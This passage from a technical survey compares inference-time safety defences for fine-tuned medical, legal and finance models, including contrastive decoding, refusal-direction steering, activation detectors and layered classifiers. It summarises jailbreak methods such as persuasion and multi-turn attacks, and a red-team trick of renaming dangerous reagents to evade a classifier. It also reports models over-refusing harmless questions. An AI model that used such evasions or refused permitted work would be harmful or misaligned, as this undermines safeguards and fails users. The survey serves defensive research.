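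SafeDecoding had little effect on ordinary helpfulness. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to varied instructions out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Vicuna's helper scored only 3.46 because it often refused harmless requests, so a developer can't just deploy it alone. In-context Defense, one of the safety prompts that worked well with PTST, lowered Llama 2's score to 3.96 in the same tests, though it slightly raised Vicuna's.

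The average time per token rose by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2. The overhead is low because the helper runs only for the first two tokens.

MT-Bench contains few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it barely measures over-refusal. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) tested this with XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal excessive caution. Llama 2's over-safety score rose from 17.83% to 80.30% with SafeDecoding. The exact meaning of these percentages is uncertain because the paper says it counts full compliance as refusal, which can't be right. But it treats a higher score as worse, and an increase this large is a serious warning for a toxicology or pharmacy service. Lowering *a* might help, but in Xu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, protection kept improving until *a* reached about 3, so a lower value would probably let more harmful answers through.

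### Steering away from a harmful model

SafeInfer, Banerjee and colleagues' own method, instead trains its helper model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. It then lowers the probabilities of tokens to which the helper gives high probability.

The method has two stages. It first adds a vector to the deployed model's activations, a form of activation steering. Then, for each possible next token, the software takes the larger of the deployed model's probability *p* and the harmful helper's probability *h*. It rescales these maximums to add up to 1, which gives a combined distribution *C*. The new value for each token is:

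*p* − *λC*, with *λ* = 0.99

If the two models assign the same probabilities, *C* equals *p*, so the subtraction leaves every token with 1% of its value and rescaling restores the original probabilities. The answer to a harmless question is therefore unchanged when the models' probabilities match. If the harmful helper assigns "Sure" a much higher probability than the deployed model does, *C* is large for "Sure" and the subtraction lowers its rank.

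The table shows the ASR for Llama 2 on four sets of harmful questions, in percent.

| Method | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | NicheHazardQA | TechHazardQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.00 | 49.09 | 31.55 | 43.00 |
| Added vector only | 14.62 | 23.64 | 19.92 | 45.57 |
| Decoding stage only | 1.92 | 5.45 | 2.34 | 8.85 |
| SafeInfer, both stages | 2.69 | 3.64 | 1.94 | 6.14 |
| SafeDecoding | 4.92 | 6.36 | 2.77 | 9.10 |

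Nearly all of the benefit comes from the decoding stage. The baseline rates are much higher than in Xu and colleagues' tests, where undefended Llama 2 had an ASR of 2% on HEx-PHI. Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each response raised ethical concerns, which is a much stricter test than looking for a refusal phrase. SafeInfer was less effective on Mistral 7B, where it lowered the ASR from 59.09% to 34.55% on HEx-PHI and from 72.42% to 48.28% on TechHazardQA.

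SafeInfer hardly changed Llama 2's general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, went from 46.90% to 46.47%, and accuracy on school mathematics from 22.29% to 22.07%. SafeInfer's over-safety score on XSTest was 20.09%, far below SafeDecoding's 80.30%. Banerjee and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so it needs independent confirmation. A plausible reason for the difference, based on the formula, is that SafeInfer changes little when the harmful helper and the deployed model make similar predictions, while SafeDecoding at *a* = 3 can turn a slight increase in its helper's caution into a refusal.

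Banerjee and colleagues also tested models with altered weights. They used an editing method called ROME to change facts stored in Llama 2, which raised the ASR on NicheHazardQA from 31.55% to 43.55%. SafeInfer lowered it to 3.16% and SafeDecoding to 6.30%. This is only weak evidence that either method would restore a medical model's safety, because editing facts is much narrower than domain fine-tuning, and the editing itself lowered the ASR on some other test sets.

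SafeInfer runs the harmful helper for every token, so each token takes two model passes instead of one. The team reduced the number of passes with speculative sampling, in which the software drafts several tokens with little compute and then checks them together. A hospital using SafeInfer would also have to keep a deliberately harmful model on its servers and prevent anyone from querying it directly.

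### Steering away from a harmful prompt

ROSE, or reverse prompt contrastive decoding, needs no second model. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run the same model twice on each message, once with a safety prompt and once with a "reverse" prompt designed to produce harmful answers. If *z* is a token's raw score with the safety prompt and *z′* its score with the reverse prompt, the software applies softmax to:

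*z* − *αz′*

This is the same as dividing the token's probability under the safety prompt by its probability under the reverse prompt raised to the power *α*. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.60 with the safety prompt and 0.90 with the reverse prompt, and "I" has 0.10 and 0.02. With *α* = 0.5, "Sure" gets 0.60/√0.90 = 0.63 and "I" gets 0.10/√0.02 = 0.71, so the answer begins with "I".

Division can also give nonsense tokens high values. With *α* = 1, a token with a probability of 0.0001 under the safety prompt and 0.0000001 under the reverse prompt gets a value of 1,000, while "I" gets only 5. This problem follows from the formula, but Zhong and colleagues don't report it. A developer could prevent it by keeping *α* small or by considering only tokens reasonably likely under the safety prompt, much as SafeDecoding uses only tokens from both lists.

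Zhong and colleagues tested ROSE on ten general chat models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. It raised the safety score of their written answers, as judged by ChatGPT, by up to 13.98 points over greedy decoding. The average gain on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, was only about one point. SafetyBench measures whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour, so the written answers are more relevant to a chatbot. ROSE also raised performance on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following, by 5.96 points.

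A developer who already uses PTST could easily add ROSE because a safety prompt is in place. ROSE might amplify whatever effect that prompt still has after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has taught the model to ignore such prompts, the two sets of scores will be similar and ROSE will have little to amplify. ROSE also doubles the number of passes for every token.

### Using the original model as a guide

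A fine-tuned domain model has an obvious source of safer predictions, the aligned chat model that the developer started from. *Proxy tuning* offers a way to use it. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), a small model goes through the desired training, and the difference between its predictions before and after is applied to a larger model that hasn't had this training. If *z* is the large model's score for a token, *z⁺* the small tuned model's and *z⁻* the small untuned model's, the new score is:

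*z* + (*z⁺* − *z⁻*)

This method leaves the large model's weights unchanged. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, it closed 88% of the gap between the base Llama-2-70B and its official chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. The experiment added alignment to a base model, so we can only infer that the method would also restore alignment after domain fine-tuning.

For a 70-billion-parameter medical model, *z⁺* could come from a small chat model in the same family and *z⁻* from the base model it was trained from. Their difference would include everything the small model learned from chat training, including politeness and formatting as well as refusals. The medical model has already had much of this training, so adding the full difference could exaggerate the chat style. A developer would probably need to multiply the difference by a number below 1.

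A simpler arrangement compares the domain model directly with the original chat model. The new score would be *z* + *a*(*z⁰* − *z*), where *z* is the domain model's score and *z⁰* is the original's. At *a* = 1, this gives the original model's predictions, so the effect of the specialist training is lost. A smaller *a* mixes the two models' scores. If the developer fine-tuned with LoRA and kept the add-on matrices separate, both models can share one copy of the weights, because switching off the matrices gives the original model. The software would still have to run the shared weights twice, once with the matrices and once without.

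The next table lists each method's formula and the extra passes it needs per token. The letters stand for probabilities in SafeDecoding and SafeInfer, and for raw scores in the other methods.

| Method | New value | Extra passes per token | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | *p* + *a*(*q* − *p*) | One, for the first two tokens only | Helper trained to refuse |
| SafeInfer | *p* − *λC* | One | Helper trained to comply |
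| ROSE | *z* − *αz′* | One | None |
| Proxy tuning | *z* + (*z⁺* − *z⁻*) | Two, on smaller models | None if suitable small models exist |
| Original model as guide | *z* + *a*(*z⁰* − *z*) | One | None |

### When harm begins later in the answer

A method that changes only the first two tokens can't intervene later, when an answer that opened with harmless background might reach a dangerous step. A user who can write the start of the model's answer could also skip the protected tokens. SafeInfer, ROSE and proxy tuning act throughout the answer, but they depend on their helper or second prompt giving different predictions once harmful text has appeared.

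Training can strengthen protection in later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly different training methods suppress the tokens of unsafe responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with the paper's own method. Training changes the weights, but a developer could use a model trained this way as the helper.

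*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for a signal of harm in unmodified models. Partway through an answer, the software inserts the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's activations at those tokens. The classifier easily separated harmful from harmless answers, and more easily as the answers grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that template tokens collect information about harm. A service could run this check at intervals and refuse if the signal is strong, although domain fine-tuning might weaken the signal or change how it appears.

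*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, a decoding method intended to give a formal safety guarantee. It treats writing an answer as a sequence of decisions under a safety constraint, and a running "safety state" tracks how well the partial answer has met that constraint. If the software solves this decision problem exactly, the probability of a safe answer approaches 1, but a practical system can only approximate the solution. The guarantee also depends on the chosen safety measure, so it doesn't cover a fatal drug dose that the measure counts as safe. Ji and colleagues report that InferenceGuard balances safety and task performance better than earlier decoding methods.

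### Reducing over-refusal

Contrastive decoding can also make a model less cautious. Self-contrastive decoding (SelfCD) compares the model's predictions with and without a safety prompt, then lowers the probabilities of tokens that the prompt makes much more likely, since these may reflect excessive caution.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested SelfCD on models they had fine-tuned themselves, which makes their results more relevant here than tests on standard chat models. They trained the base Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. They varied the safe responses, so that some began with a standard refusal and others only explained why the request was dangerous. XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless questions that sound harmful, so a higher rate of full answers is better. On AdvBench, a lower rate of compliance is better.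 The table shows these rates, in percent, without and with SelfCD.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest-Safe | OKTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and explanation | 39 → 50 | 41 → 53 | 2 → 4 |
| Explanation only | 71 → 80 | 60 → 72 | 2 → 4 |
| Explanation that names the harmful act | 80 → 86 | 72 → 80 | 4 → 8 |

SelfCD recovered some legitimate answers in every case but also produced slightly more harmful ones. When few users ask for something harmful, an 11-point rise in answers to legitimate but alarming questions could easily outweigh a two-point rise in harmful compliance, unless the harm is very severe.

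The form of the training responses made a larger difference than SelfCD did. Removing the standard refusal raised the share of XSTest-Safe questions answered from 39% to 71%. Putting even a neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", before every explanation lowered it to 44%. Kim and Kim conclude that a repeated opening makes the model more likely to react to surface features, such as the word "kill", than to the meaning of the request.

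This may help explain SafeDecoding's poor XSTest result, since its helper is trained on up to 72 refusals that mostly start the same way. Training the helper on explanations alone might make it more discriminating, but could also weaken the signal SafeDecoding uses. SafeDecoding depends on a clear difference between the models in the first two tokens, and Kim and Kim found that models trained only on explanations had less concentrated first-token probabilities on harmful prompts.

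### Using these methods on domain models

None of the SafeDecoding, SafeInfer or ROSE results above comes from a model fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The claims below about such models are inferred from the formulas and from tests on other models.

**Shared vocabulary.** The software can combine two models' predictions only if it can match their tokens. A domain model and the model it was fine-tuned from normally use the same vocabulary, unless the developer added tokens for drug names or legal terms. Models from different families may split the same word differently. Xu and colleagues trained a helper based on Vicuna that also protected Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as helpers based on those models did, but all three models come from the Llama family. ROSE avoids the problem by using only one model.

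**Access to probabilities.** A company that runs open weights can read every token's score, but one that fine-tunes through a provider's interface may get only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. SafeDecoding might work with a long enough list of top tokens, while ROSE and SafeInfer as published need scores for the whole vocabulary. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* reports using its method to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events, even though that model's weights aren't public. Limited access may therefore be enough for some uses, but the developer also needs a way to influence which token the provider's software picks.

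**Loss of specialist knowledge.** This risk is greatest when the original model is the helper. Suppose a medical model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and assigns probabilities of 0.70 to C, the correct answer, and 0.20 to A. The original model assigns 0.30 to C and 0.50 to A. Under SafeDecoding's formula with *a* = 3, A scores 1.10 and C scores −0.50, so the software picks the wrong answer. With *a* = 0.5, C scores 0.50 and A scores 0.35, so it picks the correct one. A developer who uses the original model as the helper should keep *a* below 1.

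Changing only the first two tokens limits the damage in long answers, which usually begin with general wording, but not in short answers such as a letter, a dose or "yes". SafeDecoding trains the helper from the deployed model, which should preserve more specialist knowledge because the two models differ mainly in how they refuse. But if domain fine-tuning has removed most refusals, the developer may struggle to collect any for training, as happened with Dolphin. The original model has the refusals but lacks the specialist knowledge. Using its refusals to train a helper from the domain model might be the best option, though the wording mismatch that Xu and colleagues warn about could then be a problem.

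**The original model's safety.** Steering toward the original model can't be expected to make the domain model much safer than the original. It could make UltraMedical much safer, because the model it came from, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was rarely unsafe in the MedHarm tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was unsafe much more often, so it would be less reliable for steering a medical model built from it.

**Harmful errors in legitimate answers.** A patient who asks for a normal dose should get an answer, so raising the probability of "I cannot" doesn't help. If the fine-tuned model writes 400 mg instead of 40 mg, the original model might give the correct number a higher probability, but in another case the original could just as easily be the one that is wrong. SafeDecoding would also have stopped adjusting probabilities long before the model reached the dose.

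## Reading and steering a fine-tuned model's internal activations

Decoding methods work on the token scores a model computes from a prompt. A developer can also intervene earlier, on the model's internal activations, which often differ between harmful and harmless prompts even when a fine-tuned model complies with both. A detector reads these activations and triggers a refusal if the prompt looks suspicious, while steering changes the activations and lets the model continue.

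### Computing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a working refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Finding it takes no training:

1. The software runs the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. It records the activations at every layer, at each template token between the user's message and the answer.
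2. For each layer and token position, it averages the activations over the harmful instructions to get *μ* and over the harmless ones to get *ν*.
3. It subtracts one average from the other, which gives a candidate direction *r* = *μ* − *ν*.
4. It tries each candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind. It keeps the one that best causes refusal when added and best prevents refusal when removed, with little other change in behaviour.

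Steering replaces each activation *x* at the chosen layer with *x* + *αr*. Arditi and colleagues used *α* = 1. Adding *r* to the average harmless activation then gives *ν* + (*μ* − *ν*) = *μ*, the average harmful activation, so later layers receive much the same input as they would for a harmful request. The steered models did refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

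Adding the full direction to every prompt is therefore useful for learning what the direction does, but it is a poor safeguard. A developer would need to use a smaller *α* or steer only selected prompts.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Chat models seem to encode whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it in different activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions in three chat models. Activations at the last token of the user's message grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token before the answer grouped mainly by whether the model refused. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Decided Upstream, Written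 Late* (2026) reports a similarly low value in a multilingual model.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the directions have different effects by adding a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request moved the answer toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction apparently makes refusing words more likely without changing how the model classifies the request. A fine-tuned model could therefore stop refusing harmful requests even though its activations can still be used to detect them.

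The team built a detector called Latent Guard on this signal. It compares the activation at the end of the user's message with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples:

score = cos(*h*, *μ*) − cos(*h*, *ν*)

Here *h* is the new activation, and *μ* and *ν* are the harmful and harmless averages at that position. The software averages the score over all layers and flags the prompt if the result is positive. The model computes these activations anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Latent Guard and then Llama Guard 3 on prompts that the chat models had handled wrongly.

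| Chat model | Persuasion jailbreaks | Template jailbreaks | Harmful requests it answered | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 76.0 | 93.9 / 45.5 | 100.0 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0 / 6.8 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 78.5 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.0 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 54.6 / 59.4 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

The last column is promising for professional services because it covers harmless questions that sound harmful. However, Latent Guard missed nearly half of the harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered. It also did poorly on persuasion attacks, in which the attacker rewrites a request to include arguments for complying. In some of those cases the harmfulness signal was low, so a detector based on it has little to detect.

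Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for those requests barely changed. Domain fine-tuning may weaken a detector more. Chhabra and colleagues compared activations on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and found the two groups harder to tell apart in the medical Llama 2 than in the original. They measured at the last token of the whole prompt, where the signal mostly reflects refusal, and the medical model had presumably trained on far more than 400 examples. Either could explain why the two studies' results differ. Developers can check whether a detector still works on their own model by running it on labelled prompts before and after fine-tuning.

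### How HyperSafe works

If fine-tuning moves the activations, a detector built for the original model may no longer fit. HyperSafe, the system by Aliev and colleagues, generates a new detector for each fine-tuned model:

1. The software runs the fine-tuned model on 50 calibration prompts from its own field. At each layer, it averages the activations at the final token, which gives a record of how this particular model responds.
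2. It splits each average into a direction and a length and passes both to a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network.
3. The hypernetwork produces a small side network with 12 layers and 3–4% as many parameters as the main model. This takes less than a minute on one GPU.
4. When a user sends a prompt, the side network reads the fine-tuned model's activations and gives the prompt a harm score between 0 and 1.
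5. If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers, with its weights and activations untouched.

To train the hypernetwork, the team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on 22 datasets each and trained a side network for every resulting model. They trained the side networks on about 7,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and ordinary prompts from each model's own dataset. For testing, they held out four datasets at a time, trained the hypernetwork on the other 18, and repeated this with three different groups of four.

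The table shows averages over the 12 held-out models for each family, without and with HyperSafe, in percent.

| Model family | Harmful, BeaverTails | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, HEx-PHI | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 22.4 → 0.1 | 23.3 → 0.0 | 22.2 → 0.0 | 69.3 → 68.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 19.2 → 0.1 | 18.6 → 0.0 | 30.8 → 0.1 | 73.0 → 72.8 |

No held-out model gave harmful responses to more than 0.7% of any test set. On BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, both model families were safer with HyperSafe than they had been before fine-tuning. The side networks also transferred between training methods. The team generated them for LLaMA-3 models fine-tuned with LoRA, then attached them to four models fine-tuned by updating all the weights. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

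The choice of training datasets mattered. Leaving out the instruction-following datasets raised the harmful rate on four held-out models from 0.05% to 4.88%. Leaving out the mathematics and code datasets, or the question-answering datasets, made little difference.

### HyperSafe and legitimate questions

Aliev and colleagues don't report a test for over-refusal such as XSTest, so the evidence on whether the side network blocks legitimate questions is indirect. Prompts that pass the side network go to the unchanged fine-tuned model, so any real loss of accuracy should come from prompts that the side network blocked.

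Most of the accuracy losses were half a point or less, but LLaMA-3 fell from 94.1% to 90.6% on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, and from 37.8% to 34.4% on the general instructions in Dolly. If the side network blocked good and bad answers at the same rate, it blocked about 4% of the news prompts and 9% of the Dolly prompts. Those are rough estimates, but a 9% false-alarm rate would be worse than Llama-Guard-3-1B's 7.4% on medical exam questions. Qwen2 lost no accuracy on AG News, which makes it less likely that articles about war and crime explain the blocked news prompts.

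The side network can easily become too cautious, and a developer who measures only harmful responses would not notice. When the team stopped penalising the hypernetwork for flagging safe prompts during training, average accuracy on four datasets fell from 61.6% to 48.9%, while the harmful rate fell from 0.1% to 0.0%. With 10 calibration prompts instead of 50, accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 86.9% to 82.3%, again with no harmful responses.

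The comparison with Llama Guard 4 probably overstates HyperSafe's advantage. Aliev and colleagues report harmful rates for Llama Guard 4 of 6.5% on AdvBench, 6.7% on HEx-PHI and 53.6% on BeaverTails, against 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1% for HyperSafe. But without a guard, none of the 12 LLaMA-3 models gave harmful responses to more than 41.7% of the BeaverTails prompts, and adding an input filter can't raise that rate to 53.6%. The 53.6% figure apparently counts every prompt the guard failed to flag, including those the model would have refused or answered safely. HyperSafe also had an advantage on BeaverTails because its training used other prompts from the same collection. Without a false-positive rate for either system, we can't tell which one would suit a service with mostly honest users.

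### From general tasks to clinics and law firms

The 22 datasets cover mostly general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and everyday instructions. None is devoted to law or finance. The only medical one is PubMedQA, with 500 training examples of research questions answered yes, no or maybe. The team never held it out, so HyperSafe has no published result on a medical model that was new to the hypernetwork.

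One result is mildly encouraging for legal models. The knowledge test MMLU contains legal exam questions, including one in which a man sets out to kill another. When the team held MMLU out, accuracy on it fell by at most 0.3 points, so the side network must have let most of these questions through. But this result may not carry over to lawyers describing clients' actual cases, because they don't write in the recognisable format of a multiple-choice exam.

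HyperSafe was also tested on general harmful prompts, so its results don't show whether the side network would catch harmful medical requests. The difference matters because Chhabra and colleagues' medical Llama 2 refused all 100 general harmful requests but complied with more than a quarter of the medical ones. HyperSafe may well work on a clinical model, since it worked on held-out tasks as different as mathematics and news. A hospital would still have to test it on harmful medical requests and on alarming questions from its own pharmacists. Even if it handled all of these correctly, it would not catch wrong doses in answers to legitimate questions, because the side network scores only the prompt.

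### Steering only when a detector fires

A detector can also decide when to steer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which replaces an activation *x* with:

*x* + *fαv*

The vector *v* pushes the model toward refusal, *α* sets the strength, and *f* is 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, the software measures the similarity between the prompt's activations and a second vector, computed from examples of harmful and harmless prompts. It then compares the similarity with a threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, it made this check at the seventh layer and steered the model when the similarity was below 0.048. Once the condition holds, the software keeps adding *v* for the rest of the answer.

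Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows refusal rates without and with it, in percent.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

A service with a detector could return a fixed refusal, as HyperSafe does. Steering lets the model word its own refusal, which might suit the user's question better, but the model may still comply.

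CAST can also restrict a model to one topic. A developer can compute a condition vector for health questions and reverse the comparison, so that the model refuses everything except health questions. This could keep a clinical chatbot on its subject, but it wouldn't distinguish a patient asking about a safe dose from a poisoner asking the same thing. Restricting a model to legal opinions worked less well than restricting it to hate speech, because legal questions resemble other questions more closely than hate speech does.

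### False refusals on domain models

Chhabra and colleagues tested both CAST and plain steering on 1,000 harmless instructions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify refusals. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to each domain model's false-refusal rate.

| Model | Plain steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 91.2 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 88.9 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2, finance | 93.4 | 61.8 |
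| Llama 2, law | 97.9 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2, medical | 98.5 | 63.8 |
| Average | 94.0 | 61.9 |

The result for plain steering is roughly what the formula predicts at full strength. CAST's result is harder to explain, because Lee and colleagues also took their harmless prompts from Alpaca and found increases of only one or two points on the models above. Domain fine-tuning may have blurred the difference that CAST's condition depends on, so that the detector fired on ordinary prompts. The settings may also have been poor for these models, since Chhabra and colleagues were comparing CAST with their own method, SPECTRA, which writes a similar correction into the weights, and had less reason to tune CAST well. CAST can probably do better than a 62-point increase on a medical model, but a developer shouldn't expect the increase to be as small as two points.

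### Tuning effort

CAST has to be tuned for each model. An automatic search finds the threshold, the layer and the direction of the comparison, and the developer finds the steering strength and the layers to steer by hand. Lee and colleagues say most of their experiments take under an hour to repeat, so CAST takes little compute. Other conditional methods need more compute. According to *FineSteer* (2026), AlphaSteer has to train on 12,000 general queries to learn when to steer.

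The developer also has to choose whether to take the refusal direction from the original model or the fine-tuned one. Chhabra and colleagues tested both on the medical Llama 2, using the automated GCG attack. The attack succeeded 31% of the time without correction, 25% with the fine-tuned model's direction, and 4% with the original model's direction, applied at the layer where they had found the fine-tuned model's. They wrote these directions into the weights, so the figures may not carry over exactly to steering at run time. Still, if the developer has the original model, its direction is the better one to try first.

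### Lost ability

Steering can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) measured this on Phi-3 Mini, a small general chat model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then held the one with the strongest effect on refusal at a high value on every prompt.

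The table compares steering, at two strengths, to an ordinary system prompt that advised the model to consider safety. All values are percentages. WildGuard's test prompts include disguised requests, and Crescendo is an attack that builds up over several messages.

| | No change | System prompt | Steering at 10 | Steering at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
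| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| Crescendo attack success | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

At the higher strength, the model lost more than half of its accuracy in school mathematics. It didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so the drop came from worse answers. A medical model that lost this much ability would not be worth deploying. Conditional steering should limit the damage to prompts that trigger the detector, so the detector's false alarms matter even more.

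The system prompt preserved the model's accuracy and defended against Crescendo better than steering at either strength. But it was much weaker on WildGuard's unsafe prompts, and it made the model refuse over half of the safe XSTest prompts. Other safety prompts may also cause over-refusal, which the tests of PTST didn't measure.

Researchers differ on how well steering works. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey, argues that it can control refusal reliably from very few examples. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that simple prompting often beat existing steering methods on AxBench, a large benchmark. They report that their own method, which learns a different change for each token, is the first trained method to beat prompting consistently on that benchmark. The two views are compatible, because a vector can reliably cause refusals and still work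 less well overall than a sentence in the system prompt. Adding steering to an existing safety prompt is worthwhile only if it improves on the prompt alone when tested for harmful compliance, over-refusal and specialist accuracy.

### Access to the model's internals

Latent Guard, HyperSafe and CAST all need the model's activations, which exist only while it is running. Each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers produces 4,096 activation values per token, or about 131,000 in total. A detector has to read some of these values during the computation, and steering also has to change them before the next layer runs.

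A company that runs open weights on its own servers can read and steer the model's activations, although it may have to modify its serving software, and the extra steps add some delay. A company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface usually can't see the activations, so it can't compute a refusal direction, record the model's responses for HyperSafe or insert a vector. Unless the provider runs a detector for its customers, such a company has to rely on safety prompts and external guards.

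## Combined safeguards, running costs and comparison with weight repairs

A company can use a safety prompt, a guard model and an activation detector with the same domain model. How much protection each one adds depends on how many harmful requests it catches that the others miss.

### How layers combine

Suppose one filter misses 10% of harmful requests, another misses 20%, and the service refuses anything that either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful requests. If every request that gets past the better filter also gets past the other one, the pair misses 10% and the weaker filter adds nothing. The general formula is:

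share missed by both = *mc*

Here *m* is one filter's miss rate, and *c* is the share of the requests it misses that the other filter also misses. A published miss rate doesn't give *c*, because it covers all harmful requests, including the easy ones.

If the filters wrongly refuse 3% and 5% of legitimate requests and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly refuse 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 7.85%. The total is 8% if they never refuse the same legitimate request and 5% if their mistakes overlap completely. Overlapping mistakes therefore mean fewer false refusals, but they also let more harmful queries through. In a service with 9,900 legitimate and 100 harmful queries, this pair would let through 2 to 10 harmful queries and refuse roughly 500 to 800 legitimate ones.

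The MedHarm results allow a rough test of whether a guard and the model behind it fail independently. OpenAI's moderation model missed 54% of the harmful medical queries. If the failures were independent, adding it should have cut each medical model's unsafe rate to 54% of its original value.

| Model | Unsafe rate alone | Predicted with guard | Measured with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
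| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

The prediction is close for OpenBioLLM and Mistral but greatly overstates protection for the three safer models. Multiplying published miss rates can therefore be most misleading when the model is already fairly safe.

Combining methods inside the model can also give mixed results. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests of SafeInfer, adding the activation vector to the decoding stage lowered Llama 2's ASR on HEx-PHI but slightly raised it on AdvBench.

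### Anthropic's layered classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of layered safeguards on its general-purpose Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. About 183 active participants tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows what share of a random sample of their prompts succeeded against each set of safeguards.

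| Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate without safeguards is low, probably because participants changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The input classifier stopped about six sevenths of the attacks that safety training had let through, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for normal use.

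Anthropic then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless text and new thresholds. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased compute by 23.7%. Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% and that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. But the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a pharmacy service should expect more than 0.38 points.

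The main test also exposed a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. This error initially made one participant's attack look like a universal jailbreak. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and reports attacks that exploited the separation between the older system's input and output classifiers. For example, a user could tell the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but cost 50% more to run than the older pair.

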